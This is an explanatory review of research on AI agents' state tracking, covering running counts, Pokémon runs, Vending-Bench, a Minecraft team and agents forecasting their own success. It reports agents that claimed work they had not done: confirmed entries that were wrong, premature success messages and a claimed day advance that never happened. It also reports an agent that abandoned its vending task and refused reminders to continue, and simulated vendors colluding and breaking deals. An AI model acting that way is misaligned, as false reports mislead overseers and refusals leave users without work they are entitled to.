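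After the first miscount in a run, it hardly ever found the right number again. The published error rates imply that about 5,200 lines came at or after the first miscount of their run, and 5,072 of those (about 97%) had a wrong count, so $c$ in the recovery formula was close to zero.

In a further experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's last answer at about step 100 and let the model continue. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model was updating correctly from a false value, so its turn accuracy would have been perfect even though every report was wrong. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. A single reminder was less reliable. In a test with the irrelevant text, it had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs, and the model continued from its own wrong number.

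Serval's data also support the view that new mistakes become more common even without self-conditioning. The model had to say whether it had seen each record before. On steps with no previous mistake of any kind, it made 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 afterwards. A second machine gave almost the same result. But there were few errors, and the later records included repeats from much further back, which are harder to recognise.

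*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how earlier failed actions affect an agent's success in ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B finished 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs, so the researchers also paused runs and inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the game. This lowered success by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The failures themselves therefore accounted for a drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points, far less than the 33.4-point gap in the first comparison.

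Errors in a context can also affect which new mistakes a model makes. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of seven open models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions repeated a wrong answer already in the context, even when the researchers had chosen it at random. The models also became more confident after seeing such answers, so a false note could plausibly make a model overconfident. Larger models may be less affected in some tasks. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models did better when they tried again without seeing their failed program, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

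### Correcting the notes but not the game

Deleting mistakes from an agent's history works in the running-sum task because the total exists only in the text. In a game, the agent's mistakes also change the game state, and correcting the text does not undo those changes.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this on two newer models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, using tasks that involve filling slots in a plan, such as the meals of a week. Each model continued 319 runs from the point where another model had entered a wrong value. The researchers gave it different versions of the history but left the wrong value in the plan. They measured how many of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, ended up correct.

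| Change to the history | Correct slots | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A true note naming the mistake and giving the right value | 66% | 51% with a neutral note |
| The old action rewritten as if it had entered the right value | 44% | 50% with the original history |

Both changes showed the model the right value, but only the true note indicated that something still needed fixing. That probably explains the result, although the two versions also differed in position and apparent author. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, when a change had not happened, the success rate was 45% with a message reporting failure and 28% with a message reporting that the change had succeeded. When the change had happened, the rates were 38% and 49%, respectively.

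False records of this kind also arise without tampering. In the 1,350 original runs of the planning task, agents declared 1,074 finished. In 393 of those (37%), the plan contained a wrong value that the agent had confirmed in its log as entered.

### Facts that the agent has but does not use

An agent can also be wrong about the current state even when every statement in its context is true. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines state drift as a failure in which the agent has the relevant fact in its context but acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. State drift, unlike drift in general, is an error at a single point.

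To isolate state drift, a judge model puts each failure through a fixed series of questions:

1. Was the needed fact in the context?
2. Is the correct answer well defined?
3. Did the agent address the question at all?
4. Was its answer right but in the wrong format?
5. Did it invent an answer where it should have declined to give one?
6. Did it state the current value and then reason badly from it?

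The judge assigns the failure to another category as soon as an answer points to one. It counts a failure as state drift only if no answer does and the agent's answer matches an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. A second pass then checks each remaining case for another explanation. This removed 32% to 47% of them.

| Benchmark | Failures | State drift | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|---|
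| MemoryArena, shopping | 200 | 63.5% | Fact not in context, 22.5% |
| LongMemEval, all evidence supplied | 36 | 44.4% | Should have declined to answer, 27.8% |
| MemoryArena, search | 200 | 38.5% | Fact not in context, 25.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | 200 | 19.0% | Did not address the question, 46.5% |

The percentages are shares of failures, not of all answers. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306, so the 16 cases of state drift are about 5% of the questions.

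The judges did not agree well. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4 found state drift in 63.9% of failures and GPT-4o in 55.6%. They agreed on 69.4% of cases, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Fan and colleagues count only the 44.4% that both judges labelled as drift, but two judges applying the label at random at these rates would both have chosen it in about 36% of cases. For the shopping tasks, two passes by the same judge agreed 91.6% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.17, because both called nearly everything drift. The judges' agreement on why the agent had used the wrong fact was barely above chance.

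Two people also labelled 12 failures, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed. The judge found drift in 50% of the 12, while the two people found it in 8% and 25%. Fan and colleagues therefore reasonably treat the published rates as upper limits.

"Stale" is also a misleading word for much of what they found. Ten of the 16 cases on LongMemEval came from questions that required combining facts from several conversations, and only two came from questions about a fact that had changed. In one case, a user had mentioned a 5-gallon fish tank, a new 20-gallon tank and, once in passing, a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks there were, including the friend's child's, the model answered two. It had left one tank out of the count, not used an old value.

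In this case the model answered correctly with its reasoning switched off. Over 50 questions, accuracy was 84% with reasoning off and 76% with it on, a difference that could easily be chance. Turning reasoning on corrected three wrong answers but made seven right answers wrong. These results show no sign of the large benefit seen in the running-sum task, but 50 questions are too few to rule out a modest one.

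Fan and colleagues then built StateMemBench, a benchmark in which they planted the wrong answers a careless reader would give, so nobody has to guess why a model chose them. With the full conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the planted wrong answer to 64.0% of the questions and the right one to 14.9%. GPT-5.4-Nano, the best model tested with the full conversation, got 27.7% right. The questions are designed to mislead, so these figures do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

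### Where the wrong reports come from

No experiment has measured fresh mistakes, self-conditioning and unused facts in the same game. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It classifies every error in tasks where each step uses the results of earlier ones. In one run of 64 steps, the model gave 45 wrong answers, none of which was an independent calculation error. In 19 of them, the harness had removed a result that the model needed. In the other 26, the model calculated correctly from an earlier wrong answer.

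Mehrotra and colleagues confirmed the effect of missing facts by restoring them. In a recall task, four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly answered all of the affected questions when they received the missing value, 11% when they received nothing, and none when they received an irrelevant value of the same length. In the adding task with half the needed results kept, missing facts alone should have left 36% of answers correct, but only 16% were correct because later steps reused wrong answers.

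New mistakes and missing facts introduce errors into a count, but most of the wrong reports in a long count can come from the agent correctly updating a total that was already wrong. This differs from self-conditioning, in which old errors cause new ones. Self-conditioning is strong in models that answer immediately, lowered performance by only a few points in ALFWorld, and was absent in the Qwen3 models that reasoned and still had the original evidence. A reasoning model can still copy a false total from its notes if it has no other evidence.

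Agents also make errors when they fail to use facts that are in their history. Such errors account for at most 19% to 64% of failures in the tasks that Fan and colleagues labelled, but their share in games is unknown. They probably matter more for inventories and maps, where facts change or lie far apart, than for a simple count.

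## Long runs in Pokémon and a simulated shop

Language models take hundreds of hours to play through a Pokémon game. The record of a run is far too long to fit in the model's context, so the agent has to continue from its own summaries and notes. If a note is false, the agent can keep relying on it after the evidence that would have corrected it is no longer in context.

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical games from 1996, the player catches and trains creatures, wins eight badges from gym leaders and finally defeats the champion. Progress often depends on finding a particular item or getting past a particular person.

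### How Gemini kept track of Pokémon Blue

In March 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two complete runs. The first took 813 hours, and Zhang changed the harness as difficulties came up. The second took 406.5 hours, using the finished harness and a later version of the model.

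Gemini was bad at reading the Game Boy screen, so the harness copied selected facts from the game's memory into the prompt as text. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them. The harness also built a map as the player explored, recording each tile's type and number of visits. These facts came from the game, so they stayed correct whatever Gemini wrote.

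Gemini wrote much of the remaining context itself. Every 100 turns a summary replaced the recent actions, and every 1,000 turns Gemini compressed the summaries again. It also kept three ranked goals, plus plans for exploration, emergencies and its team. Every 25 turns a second copy of the model, "Guidance Gemini", read the same context, criticised the play and pointed out any hallucinations it noticed. Gemini had no notebook of its own, and the developer's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists one only as a possible future feature.

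If Gemini writes something false at turn 50, the summary at turn 100 can repeat it and omit the actions that would contradict it. By turn 1,000, the false statement may have been carried through ten summaries and a compression. Guidance Gemini comments 40 times in that period, but it has only evidence that the player also has.

### The search for tea

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in Blue. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

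The error probably came from training data about the remakes. It was hard to correct because not finding the tea in one building didn't rule out finding it in the next. Reading the game's memory would not have revealed the error either, since it can show that the player has no tea, which an agent looking for tea already knows.

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst cases, in which false information about the game is in both the goals and the summaries. Such errors can take a very long time to undo, presumably because correcting one copy leaves the others in place. In one case, Gemini planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping that a guard would move. The report traces some of these fixations to the goal-setting and some to Guidance Gemini, the critic meant to catch such errors.

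To address the tea error, the prompt for the second run told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Gemini avoided several hallucinations based on other games, though it may also have lost some useful knowledge. The second run took half as much playing time, but this can't be attributed to the prompt because the harness and the model had also changed. Gemini finished both runs, so it got past the guard, but the report does not describe how it gave up on the tea.

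### Claude and the way out of Mt. Moon

A similar error by Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better documented. Mills, in *The blackout strategy*, followed it on Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream of Pokémon Red. This harness also took some facts from the game's memory, including the player's location and the health of its Pokémon. Unlike Gemini, Claude could write and reread files of notes, and a critic model commented on its play. (*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* points out that Gemini had more detailed labels and a text map, so the two runs are not a fair comparison of the models.)

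Mt. Moon is a cave that the player has to cross to reach Cerulean City. The error developed as follows:

1. All of Claude's Pokémon fainted inside the cave. The game calls this blacking out, and it returns the player to the last Pokémon Center visited, which was on the near side.
2. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side.
3. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals.
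4. The next time it entered the cave, it concluded from its notes that it had gone backwards by mistake.
5. The critic agreed that it had already got through.
6. Claude wrote a strategy file recommending that it lose on purpose to get out, and it did so at least eight times in a row. Each time it woke at the Pokémon Center and took this as success.
7. It eventually made it through the cave after a little under three days. An earlier run, without the blackout strategy, had taken a little over three.

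Mills reports that Claude reached the exit but doesn't explain what ended its mistaken belief. Claude may have noticed the mistake, or it may have reached the exit while still looking for the way back.

Claude was wrong about its position even though the harness displayed its location. One reason may be that Route 4 lies on both sides of Mt. Moon, with the Pokémon Center on the near side. If the prompt named only the route, the correct label would have been the same on either side, so it would not have revealed the mistake.

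The most extreme case comes from a much weaker model, a small local one described in qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on that for more than 1,800 turns, despite getting a new screenshot each turn, until qingze abandoned the run. In the recovery formula for running counts, its chance of repair was practically zero. qingze then added a rule to the prompt telling the model to treat its notes as past guesses and to test any claim that it was stuck. Later runs with the rule used a far stronger model, so they don't show how much the rule helps.

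### Better notes, but no count of the false ones

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives the company's own account of how Claude's notes improved. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. In one file, it had written that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars and that only Weedle is poisonous, which is true but of little use for finishing the game. At the same step count, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into directories, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

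One of those lessons gives the coordinates of a wall, the words "CONFIRMED SOLID" and the step number. The agent can use the coordinates and step number to go back and check, but the word "confirmed" is weaker evidence, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had regarded an entirely wrong route to Cerulean City as confirmed. Anthropic reports the number of files and badges but not how many of the notes were true.

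People who watched the stream describe a more uneven improvement. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Claude Opus 4.5 used its notes to return quickly for an item it had left behind in the Safari Zone. But it spent 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar Mansion, where it could not work out which switches moved which barriers and kept writing its mistakes down. It also took about 50,000 steps to get through an office tower, partly because it was convinced that items on the ground were worthless, when one of them was the key it needed.

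Agents can also delete accurate notes. One viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 wrote down what the switches in a late boulder puzzle looked like, which helped it with the following puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 and corrected one of its own mistakes during the run. In Cerulean City it passed a building labelled "Poké" and decided that this was the shop because the roof was blue. Like Gemini's mistake about the tea, this one came from later games, in which shops have blue roofs. Claude later found a building labelled "Mart", looked at a screenshot it had saved and concluded that the first building was probably the Pokémon Center. It could correct the mistake because it had saved the evidence as well as its conclusion. The screenshot tool was new in this run, though *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* doubts that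 it was decisive.

*On getting unstuck* reports that Opus 4.7, when asked about its favourite moments of being stuck, said a common cause was writing down a false belief and acting on it. This answer is a self-report, mostly about other models' runs, so it adds little to what the viewers saw.

Anthropic says on Claude Fable 5's launch page that the model played FireRed from start to finish using only raw screenshots. qingze repeated the first part of the game with a harness that supplied one screenshot and the model's notes each turn, and Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns. Some of its correct statements in the log did not come from the screen. At turn 78, for example, it correctly wrote that its rival was about to choose Charmander, although it had been instructed not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon, as Gemini had been in the second run. Prior knowledge was correct in this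 case, but it misled Gemini into looking for tea in Blue. Correct statements about a famous game are therefore weak evidence that an agent is reading the game state well.

### A shop with the balance on request

A vending machine business has a much simpler state than Pokémon. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run one machine with 12 slots. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates how much customers buy from the price, weekday, season and weather.

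The agent can check its money balance and storage at any time. It has to instruct a second agent to work with the machine itself, and that agent can stock products, collect cash and count what is left. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent reads only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

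The score is net worth, which is the sum of the agent's cash, the cash in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold goods. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each model and had one person play once for comparison.

| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest run | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
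| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was unreliable. It increased its net worth in three of five runs but sold nothing in at least one of the others. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the logs are clear evidence of how a small error about the stock can end a business.

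### Goods that had not arrived

Most of the failures began when the agent assumed that goods were in storage on the morning of the expected delivery date, which it had taken from the supplier's confirmation email. The goods could arrive later that day. The second agent then reported that it could not stock the machine because the items were missing. Waiting a few hours or checking the storage again would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for a more serious cause.

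In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the system had failed. It also misread the rules as ending the business after ten days without sales, and announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. From then on, it answered every reminder to continue by insisting that the business no longer existed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures still look right. One message lists $24 as stolen and $476 as still under attack, which adds up to the original $500, and $476 is also the lowest net worth in its five runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake after checking for a delivery only once, before it came. It demanded $30,926.50 from the supplier, which had in fact sent the goods. It added up that total correctly, including $154 for 77 days of fees at $2 a day. Checking only the arithmetic in these messages would not have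 revealed either mistake.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its "last few dollars" when about half of the initial balance remained, although a single query would have given the correct figure. An o3-mini agent wrote that it was advancing to the next day but did not call the tool that does so, and it made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages.

Agents rarely recovered from these episodes. One exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. By message 970 it was writing pleas for something to do, and it then began to narrate its situation as a story. At message 1,081, more than 800 messages after declaring failure, it reread an email and found that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It inferred that the goods had since arrived, had the machine restocked and made some sales.

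### Did the failures follow a full memory?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the only cause of agents' failures. They compared the average day on which each model's sales stopped with the average day on which its memory filled up, at 30,000 tokens of history. The correlation across the nine models was 0.167.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model, rising to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's mean and lowest results are identical to the cent, which suggests its row represents a single run. The higher correlation doesn't prove the opposite, because an agent that uses few messages per day reaches a later date before its memory fills and also has more days to sell. The two numbers can therefore rise together without one causing the other.

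Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, though in only five runs per setting. If the loss of old messages were the main problem, more memory should have helped. The delivery error can happen without any lost information, since an agent can misinterpret an email that is still in its context.

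Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later, harder version of the benchmark that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers and delays. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which broke a promise to a competitor but was not an error about the state of the shop.

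### Exact readings in Minecraft

The longest documented win by a team of agents came in October 2026. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents in a randomly generated Minecraft world to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

The agents wrote short programs for Mineflayer, a library that controls a Minecraft character, and read the text that came back instead of looking at a screen. Mineflayer reports the character's exact position, health and inventory, as well as blocks hidden behind rock. It also gave the agents the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase.

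These readings did not show why the dragon's health kept returning to full. The agents lit the portal to the dragon's world after about 13 hours, but none of them pointed out until about hour 21 that crystals on top of nearby pillars were healing the dragon. The team destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

Faldor and colleagues describe two false reports in the team's chat. In the first, an agent's program announced a success that had not happened, because the agent had written the message in advance without a check on whether the event had occurred. The agent retracted the message two minutes later, explaining that it came from an "unguarded script branch". In the second, an agent burned to death and one second later reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. The timing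 suggests that this message was also written in advance without a check.

### Jev and a list of choices

Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that a model called Jev finished the game in under a week in September 2026. Jev, which is not a language model, picks from a list of choices, so it doesn't have to read a screen and work out what is possible.

A program that offers such a list needs the game state, and usually gets it by reading the game's memory. Of nine well-known Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. When the harness supplies the state, the player cannot misread the screen or rely on an outdated memory of its items.

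Jev still ran into dead ends, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through them. In the other runs, too, agents made their most serious mistakes about things that a memory reading does not directly show. Gemini had text from the game's memory when it searched for tea, Claude could see its location when it believed it had crossed Mt. Moon, and the Minecraft agents could read the dragon's health but not the reason for it. Giving agents the game state removes errors about the facts it lists, but they still make errors about the rules, the causes of events and what the player has already achieved.

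Jev's result was produced jointly by the model, the coach and the program that prepared the choices. It is not evidence that Jev can describe the game accurately, because Jev chooses options and does not have to describe anything.

### What these reports measure

The headline results of all these runs are outcomes. Where the reports mention false statements, they give examples.

| Report | Main measure | Evidence on the agents' statements |
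|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5*, Pokémon Blue | Hours and actions to each milestone | Examples of false beliefs |
| Anthropic, notes in Pokémon | Files and badges after 14,000 steps | Sample notes, not checked for truth |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 in FireRed | Whether it finished | None |
| Downing, Jev in Pokémon Red | Whether it finished, and how fast | None |
| Backlund and Petersson, vending machine | Net worth and units sold | Excerpts from failed and successful runs |
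| Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2* | Average result of five runs | None |
| Faldor and colleagues, Minecraft | Time to the win, confirmed in the server log | Two false reports, no error rate |

Whether an agent succeeds at a task doesn't show how accurate its reports are. Opus 4.5 found the key in the Cinnabar Mansion with notes full of mistakes, and Haiku lost its business despite adding up its fees correctly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes a similar point about final results. It also measures separate parts of the operation, but knowing that an agent is weak at restocking doesn't show whether it knew what was in stock.

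The Minecraft run came closest to measuring accuracy. A fifth agent, the Observer, took no part in the game and was told to check the players' claims against the record before repeating them. The researchers also kept every program with its output, the full server log and all 229 chat messages sent before the win. Two false messages would be less than 1% of that total, but there may have been more, because Faldor and colleagues did not publish a check of every message. Many of the 229 are plans or warnings, which are neither true nor false when sent. A person could pick out the factual claims and check them against the log in a day or two.

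## Agents that forecast whether they will succeed

The outcome of a run is the ground truth for an agent's forecast of success, but it is a poor check on most of the agent's other reports. A self-judged reward covers one move and a probability for a hidden piece covers one fact, but a forecast of success covers the whole episode, so nobody can check it until the episode ends.

### What the forecast should equal

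Let $Y = 1$ if the episode ends in success and $Y = 0$ if it does not. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, sets this target for the confidence $c_t$ that an agent states at step $t$:

$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, as in the definition of a belief state. Suppose a player in a text adventure has four tasks left, and failing any of them ends the game.

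| Next task | Chance of managing it | Correct forecast just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the key | 95% | 50% |
| Unlock the door | 98% | 53% |
| Get past the troll | 60% | 54% |
| Carry the treasure home | 90% | 90% |

An agent at the door can rightly have 98% local confidence that the key will turn, but it should forecast a 53% chance of winning because the troll is still ahead. Hathidara also argues that local correctness is a poor target for training, because many different moves may be acceptable at the same step, while the episode has only one outcome.

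A good forecast changes during a game, but the average forecast over many episodes should stay the same. Just before the troll, every player's forecast should be 54%. Afterwards, it should be 90% for the 60% of players who got past and 0% for the rest, which still averages 54%. So if an agent wins 27% of its episodes, its forecasts should average 27% at the start, halfway through and at the end, including episodes that have already finished.

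### Reducing an episode to one number

An agent that states its confidence at every step produces a list of numbers, which researchers must summarise before comparing it with the outcome. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang and colleagues summarise it with the last value, the average and the minimum.

The last value can be much too high if the numbers describe single steps. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, prove this for a task with $T$ independent subgoals, all of them necessary, where $p_t$ is the chance of achieving subgoal $t$:

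$$P(Y = 1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \le \min_t p_t \le p_T$$

In the adventure, the agent's confidence is 90% at the last step, 86% on average and 60% at its lowest, but the chance of winning from the start is 50%. Multiplying the subgoals' probabilities to get the chance of achieving all of them assumes that the subgoals are independent. Even if they aren't, that chance can't exceed the chance of achieving the hardest one.

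If each number is already a forecast for the whole episode, the last value is the best informed. The minimum is unfair, because even a player who wins the adventure should have written 50% at the start. The right summary therefore depends on what the agent was asked. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* prompts the agent only for "your confidence level" after each action, without specifying what the confidence is about.

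One of its episodes shows the difference this makes. In ALFWorld, the text-based household game, a standard agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. It found the bowl on a desk with no lamp and spent the rest of its 50 steps picking the bowl up, examining it, putting it back and looking at the desk again. Its confidence averaged 0.80, never fell below 0.65 and ended at 0.85. Its highest confidence, 0.95, came twice, both times for examining the bowl, which was sure to work but brought the agent no closer to its goal.

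Another weakness of the minimum is that it can separate failures from successes partly by reflecting episode length. A long episode has more chances to include one low value, and failed episodes tend to be long because they run to the step limit.

### Before, during and after a software task

The most direct test of forecasts for a whole task comes from software. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent changes an existing program and tests check whether the change works. A second copy of the same model, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance of success, so the estimates did not come from the agent doing the task.

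Before the task, this second copy saw only the description and the existing program. During the task it saw the record of the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
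| After | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Tasks completed** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

After the task, Gemini had the widest gap, with an average estimate of 77% against a success rate of 22%. Its estimates before the task were even further off. If the forecasts were calibrated, every average in a column would equal the success rate at the bottom. Claude's average fell from 64% to 17%, then rose to 61% when it was given a complete change.

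The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell almost equally in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Throughout the task, the average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the agents were becoming aware of failure.

Researchers measure how well forecasts distinguish successes from failures using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding ten points to every forecast leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the calibration error.

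Estimates made before a task had a higher AUROC than ordinary estimates made afterwards for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude. Surprisingly, the models did better with less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the model reading it. In one task, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy change that seemed to handle the setting, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

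The evidence for this advantage is weak. Claude's 95% intervals for AUROC are 0.49 to 0.78 before the task and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and none of the differences is statistically significant. More importantly, all of the AUROC values are fairly close to chance, so neither kind of estimate helped much in identifying failures.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to search for faults before giving their estimates. This lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

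In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success, but the change failed. The reviewer told to find bugs had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would drop the new field before anyone saw it.

This example suggests that the prompt helps a model find real faults, but when most attempts fail, lowering an estimate for any reason usually brings it closer to the truth. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so the prompt did not help distinguish between them. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the known results reduced the calibration error to 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The search may have given those two models some useful information, although neither difference is statistically significant.

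Even the improved forecasts were poor. With the bug-finding prompt, the Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, all worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by writing "50%" for every task.

These figures may not hold for games. A coding agent gets no running score, and the forecaster here could not run the program. A game usually responds to every move, so the player has more evidence about how the episode is going.

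### Keeping doubts in the context

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* tests two ways of using an agent's confidence during play. In the first, called uncertainty-aware memory, the agent gives a confidence and a written explanation after every action. The harness keeps both in the history, which would normally omit them. For example, an agent that wrote at step 2 that it could see the bowl but no lamp reads that doubt again at step 3. The method uses no training and blocks no actions, so it affects play only through what the model reads.

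The second method, reflection, starts when the confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95. The harness returns the agent's explanation and prompts it to address the doubts. The harness then collects three new proposals, adds up the confidence for each distinct action and carries out the action with the highest total. Two proposals to search a shelf, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, would beat a single proposal to examine the desk at 0.95.

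Zhang and colleagues used 140 ALFWorld households to compare these methods with ReAct, a standard design in which the agent writes out its reasoning before acting.

| Agent | Success rate | ECE, last value | ECE, average | ECE, minimum | Brier score, last value | AUROC, last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 | 0.258 | 0.913 |
| Doubts kept in the history | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.220 | 0.963 |
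| Reflection | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.958 |
| Both | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.093 | 0.218 | 0.968 |

Keeping doubts in the history reduced the calibration error of the last value from 0.306 to 0.109. The agent completed only three more tasks out of 140, a difference that could easily be random, so the method mainly changed the agent's stated chances of success.

The Brier score of 0.220 is hardly better than the 0.225 that a constant forecast of 65.7% would get, even though the AUROC of 0.963 means that the agent was nearly always more confident at the end of a success than at the end of a failure. This can happen when the forecasts lie close together. For example, an agent that ended its successes at about 0.79 and its failures at about 0.73 would rank them perfectly, but nobody reading "0.73" would expect a failure. Such forecasts are useful only to someone who has used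 past episodes to choose a threshold between success and failure.

The high AUROC is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. A successful episode ends when the agent completes the goal, while a failed one often ends at the step limit with the goal still far off. The last confidence score is therefore closer to a report on the present than to a forecast. Even the ReAct agent reached an AUROC of 0.913.

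Reflection improved success more. In the bowl task, the agent using both methods was about to look around the same desk again, with a confidence of 0.80. After reflecting, it went to a shelf instead, then found the lamp on a dresser and finished within ten moves.

But reflection also made the agent more confident when it was wrong. Across the thresholds tested, confidence rose in more than 90% of reflections, and it often rose more in failed episodes than in successful ones. The researchers call this "delusional confirmation". The procedure probably encourages it, because it requires revisions until confidence passes the threshold and then favours the proposals with the highest values. That would raise stated confidence even if the plans were no better.

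### Training on the outcome

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts. The prompt asks for one action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that this episode will succeed. When the episode ends, every step in it gets the same label, success or failure, and the forecast earns a reward of

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

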